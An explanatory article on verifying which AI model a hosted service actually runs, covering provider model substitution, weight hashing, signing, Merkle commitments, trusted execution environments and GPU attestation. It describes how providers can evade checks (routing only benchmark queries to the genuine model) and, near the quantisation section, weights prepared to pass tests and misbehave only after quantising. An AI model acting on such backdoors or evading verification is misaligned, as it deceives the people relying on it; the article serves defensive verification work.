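# Verifying an AI model's identity, behaviour and revocation: attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

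## What has to be proved, to whom, and with which basic tools

Verifying an AI system means checking a claim about it against evidence that does not depend on the honesty of whoever makes the claim. The claim may concern which model is running, what it computed, how it scored in a test, or whether its operator still has permission to run it. The methods come from cryptography and computer security, and engineers have long used most of them on ordinary software. Applying them to models with billions of parameters is recent and still partly experimental.

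A hospital might pay for a named language model through a hosted service. Its software sends a patient summary and receives text in return. The contract and invoice name the model, but the text carries no mark of origin, and a cheaper model can also write a competent paragraph about chest pain. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, writes that a customer who pays for a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) cannot tell it from one with 7 billion if the smaller model can handle the questions asked.

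There is some evidence that this happens. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through each reseller. Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to fixed prompts with those of known models. A hospital would more likely buy from the developer or a large cloud company, neither of which the audit implicates, but like the resellers' customers, it would see only text.

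### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which transform them using the weights and mix in information from other tokens. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. From the final layer's activations, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores ℓ into probabilities, softmax(ℓ/T), where T is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring token. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

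A model defines a probability distribution over answers, so the same prompt can yield different text each time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) define the customer's problem as using prompts x and answers y to test whether P_actual(y|x), the distribution behind the service, equals P_spec(y|x), that of the advertised model. Asking the model its name fails, because a provider can add a hidden instruction that dictates the reply. Classifiers trained to tell a model from a quantised copy, whose weights the provider has rounded to save memory, scored about 50%, no better than chance. Word-for-word comparison also fails, because even with random sampling switched off, the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy across 100 queries.

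Statistical tests over many answers work better. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each answer by how surprising it is under the advertised model, corrects for the provider's unknown temperature, and counts the outliers. When a provider swapped one answer in ten, the test detected it from 200 requests with a probability between 0.33 and 1.00, depending on the model and the type of request. Its false-alarm rate stayed at or below 0.069 on 26 endpoints presumed honest. One substitute, the previous release of the same model on the developer's own platform, was never detected in one setting, even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs the weights to run the advertised model, and a hospital buying a closed model does not have them.

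### Four claims that need separate evidence

The hospital is relying on four claims at once:

1. The service runs this model, in this version.
2. This particular answer came from it.
3. The model passed a stated test.
4. The model and its operator are still authorised for this use today.

Proving that a provider has the genuine model does not prove that the model produced a given answer. A provider can own a genuine copy, let an auditor inspect it, and still answer most patients' queries with a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises benchmark questions and sends only those to the real model. Liu finds the same weakness in schemes where the verifier asks for evidence after the answer has been sent, because the provider can then run the real model for the verifier and the substitute for everyone else. Evidence that the genuine model produced an answer therefore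 has to be tied to that answer and created at the same time.

Identity and test results come apart in both directions, and the reseller audit has an example of each. For Gemini-2.5-flash the fingerprint test still picked out the right model at all three resellers, although accuracy on the medical questions had fallen by more than half; the measurements could not establish the cause. In the other direction, what one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-7B by itself. It scored 42.93% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. A buyer who checked only GPQA would have accepted it. (On competition mathematics the scores were 3.33% and 14.44%.)

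A test result also describes only the exact configuration that was tested. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model (the weights) from the agent (those weights with a particular system prompt and set of tools), the workload (one running process) and the delegated identity (what a person or organisation has allowed it to do). A test that the bare model passed is weak evidence about an agent with a different system prompt. Test results are usually reported in a model card, a disclosure with no cryptographic tie to whatever the provider has deployed.

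Authorisation can change while the computation stays the same. If the developer withdraws a version after finding dosage errors, the hospital's service may still be running it the next day, with a valid hash and a true record of the tests it passed. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) therefore gives every action two independent verdicts, one on the state of the machine and one on the permission for the action.

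A shared reference can join these claims. If the evidence about the test and the evidence about the answer both refer to the same published value for the weights, a verifier can conclude that the tested model gave the answer. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) extend this idea to a model's whole life, from raw data through training, evaluation and inference to the removal of training data. They knew of no complete implementation at the time.

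Even a complete chain would establish only that certain computations took place, not that the model behaves well. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) adds that one model can reach the same answer by different internal routes, and that checks on the model's identity or execution do not distinguish between them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if a model verifiably scores below a limit on a risk evaluation, it may remain an open question whether that limit addresses the danger.

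### Prover, verifier and adversary

The *prover* makes a claim and supplies evidence, and the *verifier* checks it. Baker and colleagues take these terms from a 1985 cryptography paper by Goldwasser and others. In the hospital's case, the provider is the prover. Under a treaty, the prover may be a government, and the verifier another government or an outside body. How much evidence the verifier needs depends on what the prover might do to fake it, and three levels of adversary cover most cases.

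A careless operator may deploy the wrong version without meaning to deceive anyone. Its load balancer may also send requests to a different variant when the right one is busy, which Cai and colleagues also list as a cause of substitution. Signed files and accurate logs can catch many of these mistakes, because nobody is tampering with the software that writes them.

A cheating provider saves money on every answer it swaps, and it controls the machines. According to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), such a provider can run its own operating system and firmware, copy or replay whole virtual machines, drop or delay messages, and collude with other providers. The design assumes that the provider cannot break standard cryptography, extract keys from the trusted hardware or forge the hardware's signatures. Much of the security of commercial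 systems depends on that assumption.

A hostile state that owns the hardware can attack the assumption that the hardware can be trusted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which ranks attackers slightly differently and puts well-funded non-state groups in the middle, says states have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits. It rates a backdoor planted during design or manufacture as the more serious threat, because editing thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on tamper-resistant devices that would enforce or report on rules for AI chips, expects covert efforts to defeat them, possibly involving hundreds of specialists. It adds that the state under inspection may have helped design the device.

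Rules at this level can be demanding, and a method that is sufficient for a hospital may be of little use between rival states. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the examples of a duty to commit to every training checkpoint without revealing it, and approval of each system before deployment, including for internal use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a comparable scale for auditors, from a review of a few weeks, largely through an API, to continuous "treaty-grade" verification designed to detect active deception.

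### The basic tools

A *hash* function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A model file of several hundred gigabytes gets a hash of the same length, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one.

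A *digital signature* ties a message to a key. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a developer signs the hash of a model release, the hospital can confirm that the hash came from the developer and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature doesn't show what was running on the computer that held the key. Sokolov points out a similar problem with records signed by an operator's own software, where the software producing the evidence is itself under suspicion.

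A *commitment* fixes data now and allows its owner to reveal it later. According to Balan and colleagues, it must be hiding, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the owner cannot later reveal different data that matches the value. The hospital might write 500 test questions, add a long random string, and publish the hash of both together before the provider names the version to be tested. When the hospital later reveals the questions and the string, the provider recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one, which shows that nobody has changed the questions. Without the random string, anyone who guessed the questions could confirm the guess by hashing it.

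A *Merkle tree* commits to many items at once. It hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single value, the root, remains. A provider with 1,048,576 logged answers can publish one 32-byte root, and the hospital can then check that its own answer is in the log with a path of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Liu's scheme builds such a tree over a summary of the activations at each position in an answer. The provider has to publish the root before the verifier picks random positions to inspect, so it cannot prepare only those positions.

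A *nonce* is a new random value that the verifier picks for each check. The hospital sends one this morning, and the provider must return a signed report that contains it. A copy of yesterday's report would fail because it contains yesterday's nonce.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give it three properties: outside software cannot read or write the program within, the memory is encrypted and protected against changes, and the chip can attest to what it has loaded. They write the attestation as

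σ = Sign_sk(Hash(Code), nonce)

where sk is a secret key that the hardware protects. The hospital checks σ with the matching public key and compares the hash with the one it expects for the approved software. The formula covers code. It identifies the model only if the weights are also part of what the chip measures, which Sokolov notes not all deployments arrange. The hospital also now trusts the chip's manufacturer in place of the provider.

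Sokolov tested a combination of these tools in a small experiment. The signed report contained a measurement standing in for the model, a nonce, and the hash of the recorded outcome. A good report passed. When he changed the model measurement, the signature was still valid but the measurement no longer matched the reference. An old report failed the nonce check, and a forged outcome failed because its hash did not match the one in the report. The experiment ran on a software emulator of a security chip, so it is evidence that the protocol works but does not show whether any real chip resists attack.

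A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or not, and asks the prover whether she did. A prover who sees the colours always answers correctly, but one who can't would survive 20 rounds by luck only about once in a million attempts. The verifier never learns which ball is red. This game has the three standard properties of a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can prove a true statement, soundness means that a false statement passes only with negligible probability, and zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Such a proof can show that an AI model's answer came from the weights behind a published commitment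 while keeping the weights secret.

A useful proof has to show that the provider knows the weights it is making claims about, which cryptographers call a proof of knowledge. Proving only that suitable weights exist is not enough. Balan and colleagues use SHA-256 to explain why. It has only 2^256 possible values, so two different 257-bit inputs must share one, and anyone can prove that such a pair exists without knowing one. Similarly, there are vastly more possible weight files than hash values, so some file that matches the published hash and produces almost any given answer probably exists.

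### Two terms without a settled meaning

"Model-internal attestation" has no standard definition. Here it means evidence of which model ran, drawn from the model's activations or the structure of its weights. Liu's activation summaries are an example, though he calls the task "substitution detection". *Towards Computational Provenance* uses "computational provenance" for a similar idea, evidence about a model's internal states that survives in the text it generates. Duddu and He use "attestation" to mean a statement signed by a TEE. Sharif's Internet-Draft, a proposed technical standard, uses the word for signatures on training data, weights, deployments and individual outputs, and leaves fingerprinting and behavioural checks out of scope.

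The term "zero-knowledge proof of revocation" is also misleading, because it usually means a proof that something has *not* been revoked. A credential is a signed statement of some status or permission. Its holder proves that it is not on the current list of revoked credentials, without revealing which credential it is. Proving that a credential has been revoked is rarely hard, because the issuer can sign a notice that names it. Neither proof shows that anyone has stopped running the model.

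## Fixing which model is meant: hashing, signing and publishing a commitment to the weights

A product name such as "version 4.2" is too imprecise to check a model against. Before the hospital can verify its provider's claims, the two have to agree on which files and settings the name refers to, and reduce them to a value that either side can recompute. Attestation reports and zero-knowledge proofs both refer to this value, so they don't cover any files or settings left out of it.

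### What the identity has to cover

The weights are by far the largest part of a model, but several smaller parts also shape its answers.

| Part | What an operator can change unnoticed if the commitment omits it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself, including a swap for a smaller one |
| Quantised version | The rounding, for example from 16 bits per weight to 4, while still quoting the original's hash |
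| Adapter (a small set of added weights that adjusts a model) | Behaviour on chosen topics, with the base weights untouched |
| Tokenizer | How text becomes tokens, so that the same drug name reaches the weights as different input |
| Chat template (fixed text that the software wraps around each message) | Hidden instructions in every conversation |
| System prompt | The model's role and priorities, such as a preference for one supplier's drugs |
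| Sampling and length settings | The temperature, the longest answer allowed, how much of a patient record the model receives |
| Safety filters | Whether a separate program blocks dangerous answers |
| Tool definitions | Which dosage database a "look up dose" tool queries |

Common practice leaves some of these out. Developers sign the full-precision weights, but people who run open models on their own machines mostly use quantised files (Liu and Tsai, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026). *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through unsigned templates and notes that signing and checking the whole release would prevent it. Sokolov observes that an operator can also disable a filter on the host machine and still produce a complete, correctly signed log.

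The parts also change at different speeds. Weights stay fixed for months, a system prompt may change every week, and the temperature can differ between two requests. A practical answer is a manifest that lists a separate hash for each part. A hash of the whole list then serves as the model's identity. For settings that vary by request, the manifest can include the permitted range, and the record of each answer can include the value used.

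*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed records for every stage from training data to individual answers, but the records have no field for the tokenizer, sampling settings or safety filters. The document is an Internet-Draft, an individual proposal that expires after six months unless Sharif renews it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) hosts the draft, but it is not an IETF standard.

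### From 62 gigabytes to 32 bytes

Take a model with 31 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes. The weights fill 62 GB. A Merkle tree over them starts by cutting the file into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), each of which holds 2,048 weights:

62,000,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 15.1 million blocks

Each block's hash is a leaf of the tree. The number of blocks is between 2^23 (about 8.4 million) and 2^24 (about 16.8 million), so the tree needs 24 levels above the leaves. The root is a single SHA-256 value of 32 bytes. To check one block against the root, a verifier needs the block and one neighbouring hash per level, which adds up to 24 × 32 = 768 bytes of hashes.

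Now suppose that someone changes the five-billionth weight. It sits in roughly the 2.4-millionth block, and the hash of that block changes. Its parent in the tree is

parent = SHA-256(left hash ‖ right hash)

where ‖ means joining the two values end to end. One of the inputs is new, so the parent changes too, and so does every hash above it up to the root. The mismatch can also be traced. Anyone who has both trees can start at the roots and follow the differing hash downwards, and after 24 steps arrives at the altered block.

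The same weights can have several correct hashes, depending on the method. Sharif's draft builds a hash tree over the model's layers, common signing tools hash files, and other systems hash a disk image. Anyone who publishes a commitment therefore has to state the method, or two honest parties using different methods will get different values and suspect each other.

With a closed model, the hospital can't recompute the root because it doesn't have the weights. It can check that the root stays the same from month to month. Balan and colleagues describe how a regulator could ask the provider to open the commitment and show that the weights match. A provider that also wants to hide whether it is using a publicly available model has to mix in a random string, as the hospital did with its test questions.

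### Signing a release

A root fixes the files but does not show who published it. Model signing ties the files to a publisher. The main format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) sets it out. The signing tool hashes every file in the release, including the configuration and tokenizer, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's files are unchanged. To verify a download, the hospital's software checks that the signature belongs to the developer, hashes the files on its own disk and compares each hash with the manifest.

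*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights between training and publication. It advises users to verify the signature just before they load the model.

Some developers and model hubs sign models, but adoption is patchy. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models, although its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls the feature experimental. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said that the data-science site Kaggle signs models on upload. He added that other model hubs, software frameworks and tools still had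 to adopt signing.

The weakest point is the server that loads the model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of machines. In its usual setup, KServe downloads the weights from an address whose contents can change, and does not verify them. If an attacker takes over the storage, the service starts normally with the wrong model. Checking the weights adds little delay if the file is hashed while it downloads. In Kliukovkin's tests, this added less than 0.1% to delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. His design for building the check into KServe was still a proposal when he described it.

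### Public logs of signed versions

Anyone who steals or misuses a developer's signing key can release a model in the developer's name. Public logs make such a release visible. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works with Sigstore, an open-source signing service:

1. The training software proves its identity, for example as a company account, and receives a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model.
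2. It signs the manifest.
3. The signature and certificate go into a public log to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed.
4. The developer publishes the model together with a proof of inclusion, which shows that the log contains the entry.

The proof of inclusion is a Merkle path like the 768-byte one above, except that the leaves are log entries. If a rogue employee signs an unapproved version, the entry stays in the log under the company's name, so the company can find it, but only after the fact and only if someone is monitoring the log. Customers can also use the log, for instance to check whether a developer has signed two different sets of files under one version name.

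The log covers only signatures made through Sigstore. Under IBM's current instructions, Granite 4.2 and earlier use Sigstore, while version 5.0 and later use an ordinary certificate chain. The newer signatures still identify IBM, but they do not by themselves give outsiders a public list of signatures to monitor.

Signing systems can also have flaws. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a bug that let an attacker with one stolen login token keep producing valid Sigstore signatures after the ten-minute certificate expired. The maintainers had fixed it on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported it.

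### Binding the commitment to a running server

A provider can publish a properly signed model and load a different one. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from trusted execution environments, built Modelwrap to prevent this.

The difficulty is one of timing. A TEE measures the software that the machine loads at start-up, and the weights come off the disk afterwards. Two servers can therefore have identical boot measurements and hold different models. Modelwrap gets round this in four steps:

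1. It downloads a model from Hugging Face, the largest public site for open models, at one pinned revision. It checks the files against the site's checksums and puts them in a standard layout, so that anyone who repeats the step gets the same bytes.
2. It packs the files into a read-only disk image, builds a Merkle tree over the image and outputs the root.
3. The operator passes the root to the kernel, the core of the operating system, as part of its start-up command. The hardware measures that command, so its signed report now covers the root.
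4. Whenever the server reads weights from the disk, a part of the kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the values don't match, the read fails and the server never receives the block.

The signed report shows that the machine started with a particular root and with code that rejects any block that does not match it, but it contains no measurement of the weights themselves. If the model is public, the hospital or anyone it trusts can repeat the first two steps and compare roots. If the weights are private, customers learn only that they are getting the same model each time.

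Tinfoil chose this over a one-time signature check because whoever controls the host machine could alter the disk after the check had passed. Kliukovkin's design allows the same tampering, but he assumes that the host is honest, whereas Tinfoil treats the host as a possible attacker.

The tree in dm-verity is flatter than the one in the worked example because each node holds 128 hashes instead of two, so 15.1 million blocks need four levels. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image. Packaging Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks on. Once the weights are in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), dm-verity no longer checks them or slows anything down.

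### When the bytes change for a good reason

A hash can establish only that two sets of bytes are the same. If the developer requantises a model with a newer tool, the root changes. If an attacker edits a few weights to plant a backdoor, the root also changes, and the new value gives no hint as to which of the two happened. (Statistical traces in the weights can still reveal that one model descends from another, which is the approach of *Training Leaves Traces* (2026).)

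A matching hash is not evidence of quality or safety either. It shows that the bytes have not changed since someone recorded the hash, but "it can't tell you whether they were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). Signatures have a similar limit. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package. The first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process and carried valid attestations. A later batch, uploaded with a stolen token, had none, which helped investigators tell the two apart. CoSAI would also let developers sign statements about a model, such as its benchmark score, but the signature shows only who made the statement, so the hospital still has to decide whether to believe it.

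When a model is requantised, a signed record can link the new file to the old one. Sharif's draft specifies a record containing hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the quantising tool, plus the rounding error in each layer. The OpenSSF group plans to support such claims in version 2 of its format.

A signature on a quantised model doesn't prove that the file was made from the original weights. The person who quantises a model is usually not its developer, and could sign a backdoored file as easily as a faithful one. The reliable check is to repeat the quantisation and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything needed to do this. They then tried to reproduce files from four that disclosed more than most. The published information was not enough to reproduce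 any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. After they worked out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe, 7 of 8 quantised files matched bit for bit on standard PC processors.

The compiler setting matters because quantising searches for the best scale factor for each small group of weights. Some compilers round after a multiplication and again after the addition that follows, while others round once at the end. The difference is tiny, but it can change which scale factor is chosen. One setting made all the tested platforms produce the same result, and it worsened the model's predictions by only 0.06% on a standard measure. A usable record therefore has to fix the original weights, the recipe, the calibration data (statistics from sample text that guide the rounding), the tokenizer and template, and the build environment. Sharif's draft has no field for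 the calibration data, and a verifier cannot learn from a hash of the tool how to build an equivalent one on another machine.

A check that allows small differences, rather than requiring an exact match, gives an attacker room to alter the weights. In Liu and Tsai's tests, evenly scattered edits to up to 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for ordinary variation between build environments. In a model with 31 billion parameters, that would be 62 million weights. Their statistical test also missed a targeted edit to the table that turns tokens into numbers, and they expect error limits like those in Sharif's draft to miss such edits too.

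An exact match does not guarantee that the quantised model will behave well, because an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that pass tests and misbehave only after an honest quantisation. Every hash in the record would still be correct, and the quantised file would still have been made from the full-precision one. The hospital should therefore test the quantised file it will use and attach the results to that file's hash.

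## Attesting the machine that runs the model

The hospital now has a hash of the file it tested, but it still needs evidence that the servers are using that file, and this evidence must come from something other than the provider's own software. Remote attestation gets it from the processor, which records what the machine loaded and signs the record with a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to extract.

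The IETF's RFC 9334 sets out the standard roles, which Sokolov summarises. The *attester* is the machine, which produces evidence about its own state. The *verifier* compares the evidence with expected values and with the chip manufacturer's statements about its keys. The *relying party*, here the hospital, acts on the verifier's result. The hospital can run the verifier's checks in its own software or hire an outside body to do so. If it leaves them to the provider, it has to take the provider's word, as it would without attestation.

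### From the chip's key to the decision

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each processor. The attestation key depends on this secret, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the public half of the key. This is the root of trust.
2. The machine starts up by *measured boot*, in which each stage hashes the next before handing over control.
3. The chip folds each hash into a register:

   new value = Hash(old value ‖ hash of the component)

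Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final measurement depends on every component and the order in which they load. Malicious code therefore cannot erase the record of its own loading. The hospital's software sends a nonce, and the chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce. The verifier follows the signature from the chip's key, through the manufacturer's certificates, to a root certificate it already holds. It then compares the measurement with the expected values and the nonce with the one the hospital sent. The relying party uses the result to decide whether to send the prompt.

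RFC 9334 describes three ways to establish freshness, using nonces, timestamps from synchronised clocks, or epoch identifiers, which are shared markers that change at intervals. Timestamps and epoch identifiers save a round trip, but an old report stays acceptable until the time limit passes or the epoch ends.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are the two main trusted execution environments (TEEs) for servers. Both protect a whole virtual machine from the host computer. Earlier TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, while a confidential virtual machine can run ordinary programs. TDX has one measurement of the machine's initial contents and further registers that software can extend during start-up. An SEV-SNP report has only a launch measurement, so measuring anything that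 loads later requires an extra mechanism, such as a virtual security chip inside the protected machine.

Step 7 works only if someone knows what the measurement should be. A hash from the provider is of little use on its own, because it could be the hash of a program that copies every prompt to disk. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), recommends that every party be able to read the source code. It gives three ways to link the source to the program that runs. The most direct is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the code and get the same bytes. The build has to be reproducible at every stage, including the packaging of the final disk image. Analysts can also compare the compiled program with its source, or the parties can adopt a program that a third party has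 already built and checked.

Programs, like weights, can load after the launch measurement. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the same gap on clusters that start many programs on one protected machine. Two programs on the same machine produce the same launch attestation, even though one might be the approved model server and the other a rogue developer's tool for copying weights. The company, which sells confidential computing, had to add a separate identity for each program.

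### Tying the report to the connection

A provider can pass every check described so far and still read the prompts. Suppose the hospital connects to an ordinary server at the provider, which forwards the hospital's nonce to a genuine TEE and returns the TEE's report. The signature, measurement and nonce are all correct, so the hospital encrypts its patient summary to the ordinary server, which can read it.

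The remedy uses a small field in the report that the software inside the TEE can fill. The software creates a key pair for the encrypted connection and puts this value in the field:

report data = Hash(nonce ‖ public key of the connection)

The hospital's software hashes its nonce with the public key it received over the connection and compares the result with the hash in the report. If an ordinary server sits in between, the software receives that server's key instead of the TEE's, and the hashes don't match. The server can't present the TEE's public key as its own and decrypt the traffic, because the private key never leaves the TEE.

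The same method works for several parties at once. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) considers a client with a private prompt and a second company with a private adapter. Each checks the report and the connection key, so neither has to trust the other's check. The client then releases the prompt, and the other company releases the key to its adapter.

### When the model runs on a GPU

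Large models mostly run on GPUs, which a CPU's attestation does not cover. The prompt, activations and weights all leave the CPU for a separate device with its own memory and firmware. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a GPU that starts in a confidential state and produces its own signed report. The system encrypts the link between CPU and GPU and, on machines with several GPUs, the links between them.

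The client now needs two reports from two manufacturers. Duddu and He check the CPU report against Intel's certificates and the GPU report through NVIDIA's attestation service. Two valid reports are not enough, because a provider could take the CPU report from one machine and the GPU report from another and run the prompt on neither. Putting the same nonce in both would show only that both are recent.

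The encrypted session has to link the CPU and the GPU. The software in the CPU's TEE requests the GPU's report, confirms that the session key belongs to the GPU that signed the report, and sends nothing until this check succeeds. The CPU's report contains a measurement of this software and the key of the hospital's connection, so the hospital can follow one chain from its connection to the CPU and then to the GPU. The CPU's report is still valid if the software skips the GPU check, so whoever reviews the source code has to look for that check specifically.

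Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe two other arrangements. In one, only the GPU holds the decryption key and the CPU passes along data it can't read, which removes the CPU from the chain. In the other, the accelerator has no confidential mode and the operator attaches it to the CPU's TEE. The paper calls this "not airtight" because data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* explores a design for accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. A small "loader" runs in an isolated virtual machine and is the only program on the inference server that handles decrypted data. It accepts only programs signed by a build server, which ensures several engineers have reviewed the code. The rest of the server's software can change every day without weakening the protection. Anthropic would rely on its compute providers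 for physical security and the hypervisor (the software that separates virtual machines), so attestation replaces only part of the need for trust.

### What it costs

Measured overheads range from about 1% to 40%, and the software setup explains much of the spread. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, tested models on Intel CPUs and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented one H100 from Google's cloud. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential AI and so have a product to sell, used eight newer B200 GPUs.

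| Hardware | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Intel CPUs (Chrapek and Copik) | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Under 10% of throughput, under 20% more delay |
| H100 (Chrapek and Copik) | Language-model inference | 4–8% of throughput |
| H100 with TDX (Wang and colleagues) | Mistral-7B | 15.0% of throughput, first token 21.8% later |
| H100 with TDX (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% of throughput, first token 27.8% later |
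| B200 with TDX (Asad and Grunseid) | Inference, tuned software | 1–3% of throughput |
| B200 with TDX (Asad and Grunseid) | Inference, unsuitable settings | 30–40% |
| B200 with TDX (Asad and Grunseid) | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues give their throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed, measured in confidential mode. The table gives the drop as a percentage of normal speed. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

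Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown in confidential mode to communication. The GPU still does arithmetic at nearly full speed, but each job the CPU submits to it has to cross an encrypted channel, which raises the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test that imitated one step of text generation with about 181 submissions, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode. When they recorded the whole step as a single job, the ratio fell to 1.04. Traffic between GPUs is the other main source of delay. It is harder to remove in software, so training is slower even when tuned.

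That may also explain why the H100 results disagree, but Wang and colleagues did no profiling that could confirm it. They also left Secure Boot off, so they measured speed on a machine that was not fully locked down. Chrapek and Copik's CPU tests and both 2026 studies used Intel's TEEs, so the table is weak evidence about AMD's.

Even the higher figures are small compared with the overhead of computing on encrypted data, which needs no trusted chip. THOR, which computes this way, generates about 0.2 tokens per second on a GPU, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential model serving on widely available TEEs.

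### From a report about a machine to evidence about an answer

A good report shows that a machine started with approved software. The hospital wants to know which model wrote the paragraph about chest pain. Duddu and He's Trusted Model Environment makes the connection with three signatures. The first identifies the model:

σ_M = Sign_sk(Hash(weights), nonce)

The second fixes the prompt without revealing it:

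σ_in = Sign_sk(Hash(input), nonce)

The third ties both to the answer:

σ_inf = Sign_sk(Hash(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)

Here π is the system prompt, and sk is again the TEE's secret key. The last hash takes σ_M and σ_in as inputs, so changing the model, the patient summary, the system prompt or a single digit of a dose invalidates σ_inf.

The hospital has its own prompt and answer, so it can recompute those hashes. It compares the hash of the weights with the one it recorded when it tested the model. It usually can't see the system prompt, and Duddu and He assume the provider publishes a commitment to it.

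Hashing the weights for every answer would be far too slow, so the software does it once at start-up. This took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to size, a model with 31 billion parameters would need about four minutes. After start-up, the evidence depends on the TEE to stop anyone from changing the weights in memory.

Asking the chip for a new report for every signature is also relatively slow, so the software in the TEE creates a signing key pair in protected memory. The chip attests the public key once, and the private key then signs the answers. The hospital follows the chain from the manufacturer's root certificate to the chip's key, then to the report with its measurement and the new public key, and finally to the signature on the answer. In one of Duddu and He's tests, chip-signed attestations added 0.07–0.13% to the running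 time, compared with 0.003–0.005% for signatures with the new key.

A provider with many customers can also put a batch of answers in a Merkle tree and have the chip sign only the root. Each leaf includes a random string to keep customers from guessing one another's answers.

In these formulas, a signature on a model's hash and an answer shows only that the program in the TEE put the two together, not that the model produced the answer. A dishonest program could hash a large model at start-up, answer with a small one, and sign that answer together with the large model's hash, and every signature would verify. Only the measurement rules this out, and only if somebody has read the measured code and confirmed that the program runs the weights it hashed.

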